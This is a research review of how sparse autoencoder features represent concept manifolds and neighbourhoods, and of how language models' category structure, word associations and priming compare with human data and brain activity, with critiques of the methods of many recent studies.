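A model's activations for a concept that varies continuously, such as colour, date or temperature, can lie along a curve or surface that researchers call a concept manifold. An SAE can represent the manifold with a small group of features used together at every point, or tile it with features that are each active on only one stretch.

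Suppose an SAE represents a circle of hues with evenly spaced features. With 12 features, adjacent ones have a cosine of 0.87. With 36, the cosine is 0.98, and an orange feature's ten nearest neighbours all have cosines of at least 0.64 with it. Those neighbours would probably all be other hues. Most would be pieces of one concept, and their closeness would depend on how many features the SAE used for the circle, even though the list would look like a tight category. This objection is weaker for days of the week, because people also treat Monday and Tuesday as separate concepts.

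*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found manifolds, in the form of smooth curves and surfaces, for days, colours, ages and temperatures in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Moving the activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's output gradually, so the model seems to use these shapes. The SAEs spread each manifold over many partly redundant features, rather than representing it compactly or tiling it neatly. Among the features for calendar years, some followed the last digit, becoming active once a decade, while others tracked the decade itself.

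Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of closeness on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. Decoder cosine and ordinary correlation failed to separate the three groups. Measuring how often one feature activates when the other does worked better, as did a statistical model that estimates the direct link between two features after allowing for all the others. That model can show that two features are related even if they rarely activate on the same token, as with Monday and Tuesday. But nine features is a very small test, and clustering by decoder direction did group the days of the week in GPT-2 Small.

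Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds also explain why SAEs differ between seeds, since there are many equally good ways to tile the same curve. This can't be the whole explanation. On a flat circle with four or more evenly spaced features, every decoder direction in one tiling is within 45 degrees of a direction in any other such tiling, close enough to pass the 0.7 threshold. The explanation works better for coarser tilings or for manifolds that curve through more dimensions.

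### Maps in two dimensions

Researchers often display neighbourhoods as flat maps made with t-SNE or UMAP. Both methods find each point's nearest neighbours in the full space, then arrange the points on a plane to try to keep those neighbours together. A plane can't preserve all the distances, because at most three points on it can be the same distance from one another, while 2,500 dimensions allow 2,501. A map of many mutually perpendicular features therefore has to place some pairs closer together than others, even when all the pairs are equally far apart in the full space.

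The methods also adjust for how crowded each point's surroundings are, so a nearest neighbour with a cosine of 0.08, about what chance would produce, can look as close on the map as one with a cosine of 0.8. Random points can form clumps, and a continuous curve can break into islands, especially if the researcher sets the method to consider only a few neighbours per point. The gaps between islands mean little. Any cluster on a map, including those some researchers report for safety-relevant features, needs checking against cosines in the full space.

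### What survives a change of SAE?

Many SAE features do recur when the SAE's size or training text changes. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models. About 70 per cent of the decoder directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the median share was 1 per cent. These results may not carry over to the internal layers of models that generate text.

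Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) address the seed results more directly in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. In language models, the features that recurred across seeds carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The features that didn't recur were mostly rare and responded to the surface form of words, but they tended to lie in regions of activation space that did recur. So a neighbourhood might be reproducible as a region even if the exact list of neighbours isn't.

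The general tendency of neighbours to be related also seems robust. Zhang and Wang found a positive correlation between features' decoder cosine similarity and the similarity of their descriptions in nearly all the SAEs they examined. This is better evidence than any single neighbour list, but it doesn't show which lists to trust.

Peng and colleagues' defence of features implies that neighbourhoods may be a product of the method. They argue that the model builds its representations from stable "atoms", and that an SAE with too small a budget learns mixtures of them. On this view, the features for Alcatraz and the Presidio lie near the Golden Gate Bridge feature because each contains the same San Francisco atom, and a less constrained SAE would place them further apart. Consistent with this, the median cosine similarity among 22 features for words beginning with *a* was 0.144 in an SAE with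 about 33,000 features and 0.008 in one with about 131,000. The larger SAE also had twice as many active features per text, so either change could be responsible. Nobody has tested the prediction on Claude.

If they are right, neighbourhoods still reveal something about the model, because the shared San Francisco component is real, but the closeness of the features would come from the SAE. Prieto and colleagues' account of helpful overlap suggests instead that the model's own directions lie close together. Related features should then stay close even in very large SAEs with loose limits on activity.

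No study described so far makes all the checks that would settle whether a neighbourhood belongs to the model. A convincing claim should pass these:

1. The neighbours recur when researchers retrain the SAE with several different seeds.
2. They also recur across dictionary sizes and levels of sparsity, with only one of these changed at a time.
3. The result doesn't depend on counting fragments of a split feature, or stretches of one manifold, as separate related concepts.
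4. The general feature is active on the specific cases it should cover, so absorption isn't producing the closeness.
5. Researchers report encoder cosines and co-activation as well as decoder cosines, and explain any disagreement.
6. The neighbourhoods are clearly more meaningful than those in SAEs with random or nearly random decoders.
7. The pattern holds in the full space as well as on a map.
8. The model's dense activations show the same relation. If the average activations for "robin" and "sparrow" are closer than those for unrelated words of similar frequency, the closeness can't be a product of the SAE.

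## Do models group concepts as people do?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have had tables of people's judgements about which items belong to a category, such as bird or furniture, and how typical each item is. In August 2026 Bolik and colleagues used these judgements to test SAE features. They repeated an earlier study of dense activations, but replaced each word's activations with the set of features active on it. Comparing the two results shows whether an SAE brings a model's groupings closer to human ones.

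### Categories in dense activations

In the earlier study, *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three classic datasets, from 1973, 1975 and 1978, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They put each item into the sentence "This is a ..." and recorded the activations on the item's tokens in more than 40 models. Then they sorted the items into as many clusters as there are human categories, and scored how well the clusters matched those categories with adjusted mutual information, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

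At each model's best layer, the score was about 0.55, far above chance. A score of 1 isn't a realistic target because human categories have fuzzy boundaries. For example, the 1978 dataset includes people's ratings of a band-aid as an item of clothing. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, an older Google model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as high as models a hundred times larger. The word embedding models Word2Vec and GloVe did about as well as recent language models, so word co-occurrence alone may be enough to recover these categories.

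Agreement within categories was much weaker. Shani and colleagues took the cosine between each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated it with human typicality. These are the rank correlations for the 1975 dataset, the largest of the three:

| Model | Input embeddings | Layer with the best categories |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.35 | (has no layers) |
| GloVe | 0.33 | (has no layers) |
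| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.14 | 0.11 |

In most models, the input embeddings (the vectors before any layer has processed them) reflected typicality better than the layer that best separated the categories. This may be because a layer that places all birds close together leaves less room for differences between them.

The study is inconsistent in some details. The main text gives an average category score of about 0.45 for input embeddings, but the appendix lists 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and at most about 0.03 for Llama 3.1 70B. Bolik and colleagues got 0.06 to 0.12 for the models they tested, so the lower figures are probably right. The appendix also describes the typicality measure as similarity to the centre of a cluster instead of to the category name. These inconsistencies don't change the broad result, which Bolik and colleagues reproduced.

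### Compression against meaning

Shani and colleagues also asked how efficiently people and models sort concepts. Any set of categories has to trade off two costs. A few broad categories are simple but lump together unlike things, while many narrow ones keep the differences but take more information to specify. For *n* items, with *n*<sub>c</sub> of them in category *c*, they combined the two costs into one number:

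$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\log_2 n-\frac{1}{n}\sum_c n_c\log_2 n_c}_{\text{complexity}}+\beta\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_c\sum_{i\in c}\|\mathbf{e}_i-\bar{\mathbf{e}}_c\|^2}_{\text{distortion}}$$

Complexity is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is. For eight words, it is 0 bits if they all share one category, 1 bit if they form two categories of four, and 3 bits if each has its own. Distortion is the average squared distance from an item's embedding **e**ᵢ to the mean embedding of its category. The constant β, which they set to 1, determines how much distortion counts relative to complexity.

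Clusters of the models' embeddings always had a lower (better) total than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories because they are more useful for flexible reasoning.

The comparison can't support that conclusion because it favours the models. It measures distortion in the model's own embedding space, and k-means chooses clusters to make that distortion small, while the human categories weren't fitted to those embeddings. Complexity can favour the models too, since uneven clusters score lower. For example, splitting eight words into seven and one gives 0.54 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. A fairer test would also score both sets of categories in a space built from human similarity judgements, where the human categories might well do better.

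### Sets of active features

Bolik and colleagues kept the datasets and the sentence template but changed the measure of similarity. For each word, they collected every SAE feature that was active on any of its tokens. The Jaccard similarity of two words is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If "robin" activates 50 features and "bird" 40, with 18 in common, the score is 18/72, or 0.25. For comparison, they took the cosine between the two words' dense activations at the same layer. They clustered the words by each measure and scored the clusters against the human categories. These are the best scores at any layer:

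| Model | Dense activations | SAE features (range across SAEs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.38–0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.49 | 0.39–0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.37–0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.36–0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.27–0.44 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Only 4 of the 35 SAEs beat the dense activations, and all four were among those with the most active features per token. So SAE features carry a good deal of human category structure, but usually a little less than the activations they come from.

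The SAE features matched human typicality judgements no better than the dense activations did. For both, the correlations in most categories were scattered around zero. Some scatter is inevitable because the categories in the 1973 dataset have only six items each, and the correlation between two unrelated rankings of six items has a standard deviation of about 0.45. The results therefore rule out a strong link, but not a weak one of the size that Shani and colleagues found. The overlap scores agreed much better with the dense cosines from the same layer than with people's judgements.

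Feature absorption can make a penguin look like a better example of a bird than a robin. But it can't be the main cause of the low scores, because the dense activations, which have no SAE features, scored just as low.

Jaccard similarity has a more serious limitation as evidence about neighbourhoods, because it counts only identical features as overlap. If "Monday" activates one weekday feature and "Tuesday" another, the two features add nothing to the overlap, however close their decoder directions are. Jaccard similarity also ignores how strongly each feature is active. A measure that counted neighbouring features as partial matches would test feature neighbourhoods more directly, and it could be computed from the same data.

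### What happens to a shovel when it is yellow

Bolik and colleagues then tested whether a word's set of features is stable. If each feature stands for a property, "yellow shovel" should activate the features for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". They wrote 200 sequences in which a noun gains up to five adjectives, mostly for colour, size or condition, and compared the features active on the noun before and after adding the adjectives.

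Adding adjectives to a noun typically deactivated between 20 and 60 per cent of its original features. The loss was usually greater in later layers and grew with each adjective, though the first had the largest effect. If "shovel" activates 100 features, and adding "yellow" removes 40 and introduces 40 others, the Jaccard similarity between the word's features with and without the adjective is 60/140, or 0.43. Overlap between two different words must be at least as sensitive to the sentence they appear in.

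They looked for an explanation in several places:

- SAEs might simply be unable to combine features. But on artificial data with known, nearly perpendicular features, sufficiently wide SAEs mostly kept both sets when two features appeared together.
- The information might have been present earlier. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model, about 60 per cent of the lost features had been active in a previous layer, usually on the noun. In later layers the proportion fell again.
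- New features might interfere with old ones. Adding random decoder directions to the activations switched off a similar number of features in some layers, but the effect didn't grow with depth as the real losses did.
- A more specific feature might absorb the general one. The Gemma SAEs use a training method that reduces absorption, yet they lost features at much the same rate as the others.

The result is a problem for anyone who treats a concept's active features as a list of its properties. It is weaker evidence that models differ from people, because Bolik and colleagues collected no human judgements for this experiment. They reasonably assumed that a yellow shovel is no less of a shovel, but a broken shovel does lose some of a shovel's usual properties. They also counted every lost feature, whether or not it related to shovels. For example, a feature that marks the first word after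 "a" should switch off on "shovel" when an adjective comes in between.

### Closer agreement when the model reads a definition

The best evidence that models group concepts as people do comes from dense activations obtained in a different way. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed models a few descriptions paired with words, then gave them another description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had them supply the word. The researchers took the vector for each concept from the activations the model uses to predict the word, before the word itself appeared. With 24 examples, Llama 3 70B produced exactly the right word 89 per cent of the time.

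They compared these vectors with SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs that people have rated for similarity. Raters were told to ignore association, so "clothes" and "closet" get a low score even though each brings the other to mind. A model that placed words close together merely because they share a context would therefore do badly on it.

Llama's vectors had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the human ratings, compared with 0.46 for FastText, a word embedding model, and 0.51 for vectors that represent separate senses of a word. Xu and colleagues argue that word embeddings mainly capture association, while the language model also represents similarity itself. This is the strongest sign so far that a model's internal layout contains category links beyond those in simple word embeddings. Nobody has tried the same test on the decoder directions of SAE features, so it is not yet known whether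 the result applies to them.

A second test used the THINGS database, a collection of everyday objects. People saw pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out. Guessing would match their choice a third of the time, and because people disagree with each other, the best achievable score is about 68 per cent. Llama's vectors matched people's choice in 52 per cent of cases and FastText's in 43 per cent. That puts Llama about 56 per cent of the way from guessing to the best achievable score, and FastText about 30 per cent. Llama did worst when people relied on colour or texture, as you'd expect of a model trained only on text.

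Xu and colleagues also predicted how people rate the members of a category on particular scales, such as the speed of different animals. The median correlation was 0.82 across 52 combinations of category and scale. Shani and colleagues found almost no such structure within categories, although both studies tested Llama 3 70B. The most likely explanation is that the vectors contain this information but a single cosine with the category name doesn't reveal it. A typical bird is average in size, flies and sings, and its vector can encode these traits without pointing any closer to the vector for "bird".

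The definitions may also account for some of the advantage, since "natural satellite" identifies what kind of thing the moon is, whereas FastText received only the word. A fairer baseline would build a vector from the words of the definition, to show how much of the advantage comes from the definitions.

### Weaker agreement elsewhere

*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, a 2026 review, warns that such conflicts are to be expected. It treats the match between distances in a model and human judgements as an assumption that needs its own justification. The scores can change with the layer, the way the model splits words into tokens, and whether a category is represented by its name or by the average of its members. The studies by Shani and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues differ in nearly all of these choices.

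Studies of models' answers also have mixed results. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues, who analysed 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about 1,854 objects, made by people and two models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision. They reduced each group's choices to 66 dimensions, many of them easy to name, such as "animal-related". The models' dimensions matched the human ones well. But the models made these choices when prompted, so the choices don't show how the models arrange the objects internally.

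Models agree less closely with people on figurative language. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), different groups of people agreed on how sentences relate, with correlations of 0.95 or more. In the second of its two studies, the correlations between models and people were 0.55 to 0.75 for sarcasm and Gen Z slang. GPT-4 matched people most closely and Llama least. The category datasets consist mostly of concrete nouns, so they may overstate how closely models match people.

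A model can also be consistent without being human-like. In *Consistency Without Alignment*, Huynh (2026) had seven models describe a hidden pair of objects by choosing from a fixed menu, with options such as "about the size of a football". Human ratings of the objects determined which options were good. Under each of three scoring rules, every model's choices depended reliably on the objects. But in 8 of the 21 combinations of model and rule, the choices were statistically indistinguishable from random picks when judged against the human ratings. Huynh hasn't yet tested people on the task, so they might fall short of this standard too. Still, the result suggests caution about Xu and colleagues' finding that Llama's layout of concepts hardly changes with the examples it sees, because only comparison with human data can show whether a stable layout is like ours.

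### Do SAE features form hierarchies?

Collins and Quillian's hierarchy had canary below bird and bird below animal. Grandien and colleagues set out what a set of SAE features would need in order to count as a hierarchy. Each feature should be interpretable to begin with. They then list six requirements for a general "parent" feature and its more specific "children", which they illustrate with tennis. The last column gives their findings for an ordinary TopK SAE:

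| Requirement | Example | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Children are more specific than their parent | "Tennis racket" is narrower than "tennis" | Mostly met |
| Children resemble one another | "Racket" and "serve" both concern tennis | Mostly met |
| An active child implies an active parent | No racket without tennis | Met largely by construction |
| The parent is usually at least as strong as the child | Evidence for a serve is evidence for tennis | Weak |
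| An active parent usually has an active child | Tennis appears in some specific form | Weak |
| Parent and child strengths rise together | Stronger "racket", stronger "tennis" | Weak |

The third requirement is partly met automatically because the researchers linked two features only when one was nearly always active alongside the other. Their data are images, so the scores may not carry over to features for text. They compared six types of SAE on three image encoders and found similar main trends for all three.

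Most of the hierarchies were shallow. In the ordinary SAE trained on CLIP, a model that learns from captioned images, about 2,100 features belonged to the hierarchy but only 80 were at the third level or deeper. The exception was an SAE that learns to reconstruct its input at several levels of sparsity at once, which had about 1,150 of its 3,300 features at those levels. Another SAE design builds in a hierarchy by sorting all its features into groups of 16 under a parent, but the children were rarely more specific than their parents.

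Grandien and colleagues also describe a "soft" form of absorption, in which both features are active but the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger. SAEs designed to prevent ordinary absorption still had this problem. Soft absorption would especially distort typicality judgements, because a clear example of a robin could produce a weaker "bird" signal than a doubtful example.

Their definition of a hierarchy is looser than the psychological one. A racket is associated with tennis but isn't a kind of tennis. In one of their best examples, a feature for chickens has children for roosters, hens and eggs, though an egg is only associated with chickens. Another parent, "pool", covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, which share little except a word. Good scores on these requirements would therefore show that some features are broader than others, but not that they form categories.

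### Agreement with brain activity

Brain scans allow a comparison that doesn't depend on people's explicit judgements. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B and used the features to predict brain activity in eight people listening to stories. GPT-4 sorted the features into types, and two people checked a sample. At the best layer of GPT-2 XL, predictions from semantic features alone had a correlation of 0.285 with the recorded activity, compared with 0.304 for all features and 0.213 for random features with the same total variance.

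In the more interesting test, the researchers used earlier neuroscience to predict which of five brain regions should respond to each of five kinds of meaning: concrete things, events, emotion, social life and space. They marked 10 of the 25 combinations as expected matches. The observed pattern had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these predictions, which is high because yes-or-no predictions of this sort can't score above about 0.85. Simple word ratings, such as how concrete or pleasant each word is, reached only 0.31.

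Guo and colleagues report that 7 of the 25 combinations were statistically significant, 6 of them expected. They then list eight, all expected, so the exact count is uncertain. The individual correlations are small, at 0.12 to 0.14, and each explains less than 2 per cent of the variation in activity.

These results are good evidence that SAE features separate kinds of meaning that the brain also separates, but they aren't evidence about neighbourhoods, because the predictions don't use decoder directions. The method takes the strength of each feature over time and fits a weight for each small region of the brain. Changing the angle between two features' decoder directions would not change the predictions if the features' strengths stayed the same. The kinds of meaning came from neuroscience and from GPT-4's labels, not from which features lie close together.

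A match in location also does not mean that the brain and the model process language in the same way. A story that describes a room activates both spatial features in the model and spatial regions in the listener's brain. Guo and colleagues also switched off the semantic features and found that the predictions got much worse. This confirms that those features carry the relevant information, but they intervened only on the model.

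Researchers could use the same data to test neighbourhoods by checking whether features with similar decoder directions also have similar maps of weights across the brain. They would need to compare pairs of features that are active together equally often, because features that are active at the same times tend to get similar maps whatever their decoder directions.

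## Do models reproduce human word associations and priming?

Word association is one of the few psychology experiments that researchers can run on a language model almost unchanged. They give the model a cue, ask for the first words that come to mind, and compare the answers with human norms. This shows whether the model behaves like people on the task psychologists use to map semantic memory, but not how it arranges concepts internally.

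### Association norms from language models

For *The “LLM World of Words” English free association norms* (2025), Abramski, Improta and colleagues gave the 12,282 English cues from Small World of Words to Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all modest models by the standards of late 2026. They prompted each model for the first three words it associated with the cue, with "water, beach, sun" as sample answers to "sea". They repeated the prompt 100 times per cue to match the 100 people who had responded to each cue in the human data. Standardising spellings and merging plurals with singulars left 11,545 cues and more than 3 million answers from each model.

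They then turned each set of answers into a network. Two words are linked if one is an answer to the other, and the link's strength is the number of times out of 100 that it was given. If the answers go in both directions, the network keeps only the larger number, so it loses the asymmetry between "canary" and "bird". The researchers also dropped links that occurred only once and words missing from WordNet, a large lexical database. The last two rows of the table cover only words that appear in both networks:

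| | People | Mistral | Llama | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different answers | 116,640 | 41,369 | 105,367 | 15,275 |
| Links in the network | 317,344 | 199,103 | 546,866 | 64,599 |
| Human links that the model also has | | 31% | 30% | 16% |
| Model links that people also have | | 49% | 19% | 76% |

Haiku produced few links, but most of them were also in the human network. Llama produced far more links than people did, and four in five of them were not in the human network. Some of the models' links were errors. For example, Mistral often produced "input" or "output", apparently because those words were in the prompt.

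Some of the apparently low overlap may be due to chance, since a second group of 100 people wouldn't reproduce all the human links either. If 2 per cent of people would give a particular answer, the chance that at least two people in a group of 100 give it is only about 60 per cent, so the link would often be missing from a second human network. Abramski and colleagues don't compare two groups of people, so we can't tell how much of the mismatch comes from the models.

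### Simulated priming

Abramski and colleagues checked their networks by simulating priming. They activated a prime and let the activation spread. At each step, a word kept part of its activation and passed the rest to its neighbours in proportion to the strength of the links. After the last step, the researchers recorded how much activation had reached the target, correcting for well-connected words, which collect activation from many neighbours. They used 50 targets from the Semantic Priming Project, each with one related and one unrelated prime.

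In all four networks, related primes sent more activation to the targets than unrelated primes did. Across the 100 pairs, people tended to respond faster to targets that received more activation. The rank correlation between activation and response time was −0.63 for the human network and between −0.61 and −0.66 for the models, with Haiku's slightly stronger than the human network's.

This was a very easy test. The effect size for the human reaction times was 0.87, the highest value the statistic can reach with 50 targets, so people must have responded faster after the related prime for practically every target. In the multilingual data of Buchanan and colleagues, only about 75 per cent of pairs showed priming in any one language. At that rate, the chance that all 50 targets would show priming is less than one in a million. The paper doesn't explain how the 50 targets were chosen, but they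 are clearly not typical.

The correlation is also less informative than it looks because it mixes related and unrelated pairs. Suppose every related pair had more activation and faster human responses than every unrelated pair, but activation and speed were otherwise unconnected. The rank correlation would still be −0.75. The simulation therefore shows that the models' associations can separate related words from unrelated ones, but not that stronger links in the network predict stronger priming.

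### One typical person or a varied crowd?

Asking a model the same question 100 times isn't the same as asking 100 people. How much the answers vary depends on the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more or less random. If an answer has probability *p*ᵢ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature *T* is

$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If a model gives two possible answers probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, a temperature of 2 changes these to 67 and 33 per cent, and a temperature of 0.3 changes them to 99 and 1 per cent. For words made of several tokens, this adjustment applies to each token in turn. Abramski and colleagues didn't report the temperature they used.

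Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, repeated the procedure with 490 of the cues at four temperatures, using Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Qwen2.5 32B. Looking only at first answers, they counted how many different ones each cue received and scored how common they were among people. The score is how many standard deviations an answer's human frequency is above the average for that cue's answers.

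A model can score higher than people do. Suppose people give three answers to a cue, with frequencies of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The scores of these answers are about 1.30, −0.16 and −1.14, so people average 0.62. A model that always gives the most common answer gets 1.30. These are the averages over all the cues:

| | Temperature | Different answers per cue | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 38.4 | 1.67 |
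| Mistral 7B | 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 6.8 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

Qwen gives typical human associations but varies them much less than people do. It always answered "beach" with "sand", an answer that 47 per cent of people gave. Raising the temperature made Mistral and Llama almost as varied as people, but many of the additional answers were ones that people rarely or never give. No combination of model and temperature matched people in both the variety and the typicality of its answers.

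Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that larger models are more uniform. They may be right, but they tested only one larger model, and it differs from the other two in more than size. Qwen's answers are so uniform that nearly all its association strengths are 0 or 100 per cent, so its norms can't show whether "sand" is more strongly linked to "beach" than "sea" is. For an open model, it would be better to use the probabilities of the answers directly.

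People and models were more alike in some general tendencies. Both tended to respond to rare cues with more common words, and to abstract cues with more concrete ones.

### The overall shape of the network

Models seem to reproduce the broad organisation of human associations better than the individual links. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) compared human associations with those of the same three models that Abramski and colleagues used. The words came from theories of personality, stereotypes and morality. Human and model networks shared fewer than half of their words, but all the networks were "small worlds", in which a word's neighbours tend to be linked to each other and a short path connects almost any two words.

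Zhang and Ma also divided each network into communities, which are groups of words with many links to each other and few to other words. The models' communities matched the human ones better than chance but only partly, and Mistral's matched most consistently. Small-world structure is weak evidence that the models' networks resemble human ones, because very different kinds of network have it. The match between communities is more informative because it depends on which words are grouped together.

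Xiao, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-likeness of LLMs in the Mental Lexicon*, used two larger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the models' associations were less varied than people's and less closely related to reaction times. But when Xiao and colleagues used random walks to calculate how related two words were, the results agreed with human judgements nearly as well as results based on human norms did. This makes sense because other routes between two words can make up for a human link that the model lacks.

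### Emotional words and missing opposites

Human and model associations differ in the kind of link between the cue word and the response. Vintar and Javoršek (2025), in *The truth is no diaper*, compared human and model associations to 40 emotional words in Slovene, half positive and half negative. They asked three models what each word brought to mind: Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GaMS-9B, which is adapted to Slovene.

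The overlap with human answers was 23 per cent for Claude, 18 per cent for Llama and 14 per cent for GaMS. Vintar and Javoršek note that the overlap between people doesn't usually exceed 40 per cent, so Claude's score was a little over half of a realistic maximum.

The models' answers also tended to be more emotional than people's. On a scale from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), people's answers to the negative words averaged 0.37, compared with 0.25 to 0.29 for the models. For the positive words, people averaged 0.73, Llama and Claude 0.78, and GaMS 0.71.

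Vintar and Javoršek think opposites may explain part of this. People often answer a word with its opposite, which pulls the average towards the middle. The models almost never did this, and mostly gave synonyms and words of the same grammatical type. For "dangerous", the models' answers included "risky" and "hazardous", while people's included "man" and "dog".

If this pattern is general, prompted models rely more than people do on similarity of meaning and less on links from experience. It would also differ greatly from human norms, in which opposites are among the most common answers. But the sample is tiny and the comparison of answer types was informal. The wording of the prompt may matter too. The English study gave "beach" and "sun" as sample answers to "sea", which could steer a model towards associates rather than synonyms.

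### Five association tasks

Song, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Which Model Mimics Human Mental Lexicon Better?*, compared three kinds of model on five tasks. For word embedding models such as Word2Vec and FastText, and for older language models such as BERT and GPT-2, they chose the answer by cosine similarity. They prompted three newer models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. An answer counted as correct if it was the one most people gave. The table shows the best score for each kind of model:

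| Task | Word embeddings | Older language models | Prompted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most common human answer from three words | 83% | 71% | 87% |
| Produce the most common human answer | 6% | 5% | 36% |
| Find the word that five cues have in common | 24% | 14% | 36% |
| Choose the most related pair among three words | 69% | 54% | 62% |
| The same, with distantly related words | 66% | 58% | 63% |

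Song and colleagues conclude that neither word vectors nor prompted models are human-like on all five tasks. The scores can't establish this because there is no human score to compare them with. People often don't choose the most common answer. Someone whose answers followed the human norms would give the most common answer to "beach" only 47 per cent of the time. Given the words "fear", "guest" and "price", 42.5 per cent of people chose the most popular pair, fear–price. A score of 36 per cent on the second task might therefore be close to what one person would get, or even above it.

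The researchers also conclude that prompted models are better at similarity, which the first two tasks are meant to test, and that word embeddings are better at relatedness, which the last two are meant to test. This split doesn't match the difference between category and association, because the answers in the first two tasks come from association norms, and one item in the fourth is "banana, cherry, pineapple", three members of the same category. Word embeddings also lose their advantage with a better prompt. When Song and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 more detailed instructions and a few examples, its score on the fourth task rose from about 51 to 75 per cent, above the best word embedding model.

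The comparison was also uneven because, on the second task, the embedding models had to rank more than 100,000 words by cosine, while the prompted models could write a list. The low cosine scores may show only that the nearest vector is a poor predictor of the word people say first, so they don't establish that the embedding models lack the associations.

### Predicting reaction times from a graph

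Researchers can also use priming to compare models with people, by checking whether a model's associations predict how fast people respond rather than whether those associations match human ones.

Kinney (2025), in *LLM-Generated Semantic Networks Predict Semantic Priming Effects*, had Google's Gemini build graphs of the 4,988 words in the Semantic Priming Project. For each word, the prompt listed all the others and asked which were related to it and how. Gemini linked "abdomen" to "stomach" and "body", for instance. Kinney produced 32 graphs by running Gemini 1.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro with four temperatures and four output length limits. The distance between a prime and a target was the smallest number of links between them.

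In all 32 graphs, people responded more slowly when the target was farther from the prime. Flash's graphs predicted reaction times better than Pro's, even though about a quarter of Flash's proposed links involved words that weren't on the list, compared with 6 per cent of Pro's. Flash's graphs were denser, and all but one had a path between every pair of words. Pro's graphs left some words in disconnected groups, and in the worst of them people responded about as fast to targets with no path from the prime as to targets very close to it.

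Kinney cautiously suggests that people, too, may build their semantic networks quickly and without much deliberation. The simpler explanation is that distance is a more useful measure in a connected graph, however it was built.

The relationship between distance and reaction time is reliable but small. In the best graph, the coefficient for distance was 0.044. If this is in standard deviations of reaction time, as its size suggests, distance accounts for about 0.2 per cent of the variation across the 423,889 trials. A low figure is expected because single responses are extremely noisy. A better baseline is a predictor based only on whether a pair is related. If related primes speed responses by 0.12 standard deviations, as Buchanan and colleagues found in their own data, and half the pairs are related, this predictor would have a coefficient of about 0.06. So distance in the graph might add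 nothing beyond whether a pair is related.

Kinney reports neither this baseline nor a noise ceiling, and doesn't compare Gemini's graphs with graphs made from human norms. All the related pairs in the Semantic Priming Project come from association norms, so we can't infer much from the result about pairs that share only a category.

### ACT-R and the fan effect

Meghdadi, Duff and Demberg (2026), in *Integrating language model embeddings into the ACT-R cognitive modeling framework*, gave a clearer account of what similarity adds. ACT-R is a computer model of human thought that predicts how long it takes to retrieve something from memory. In a simplified form, the activation of a word *i* after a prime *j*, and the time needed to retrieve it, are

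$$A_i=B_i+S_{ji},\qquad T_i=Fe^{-fA_i}$$

*B*ᵢ is higher for words that a person has met often, *S*ⱼᵢ is the activation that spreads from the prime, and *F* and *f* are constants. Retrieval gets faster as activation rises, but each further increase makes less difference. A common word is already highly active, so a related prime should speed up its retrieval less than that of a rare word. People show this pattern, and the ACT-R model reproduced it.

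In standard ACT-R, activation spreads between items that share an attribute, and

$$S_{ji}=S-\ln(\mathrm{fan}_j)$$

Here *S* is a constant and the fan is the number of items in memory that share the attribute, including the prime. Suppose *S* is 4 and "snow" and "ski" are the only winter words. "Ski" then receives 4 − ln 2, or about 3.3. If there are ten winter words, it receives about 1.7. This drop is called the fan effect, in which a cue activates each item less when it is linked to more of them.

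The fan effect should also make priming asymmetric. "Termite" has few close associates and "wood" has many, so "termite" should prime "wood" more than "wood" primes "termite". Experiments with hand-picked pairs have often found no such difference, which is evidence against this version of spreading activation.

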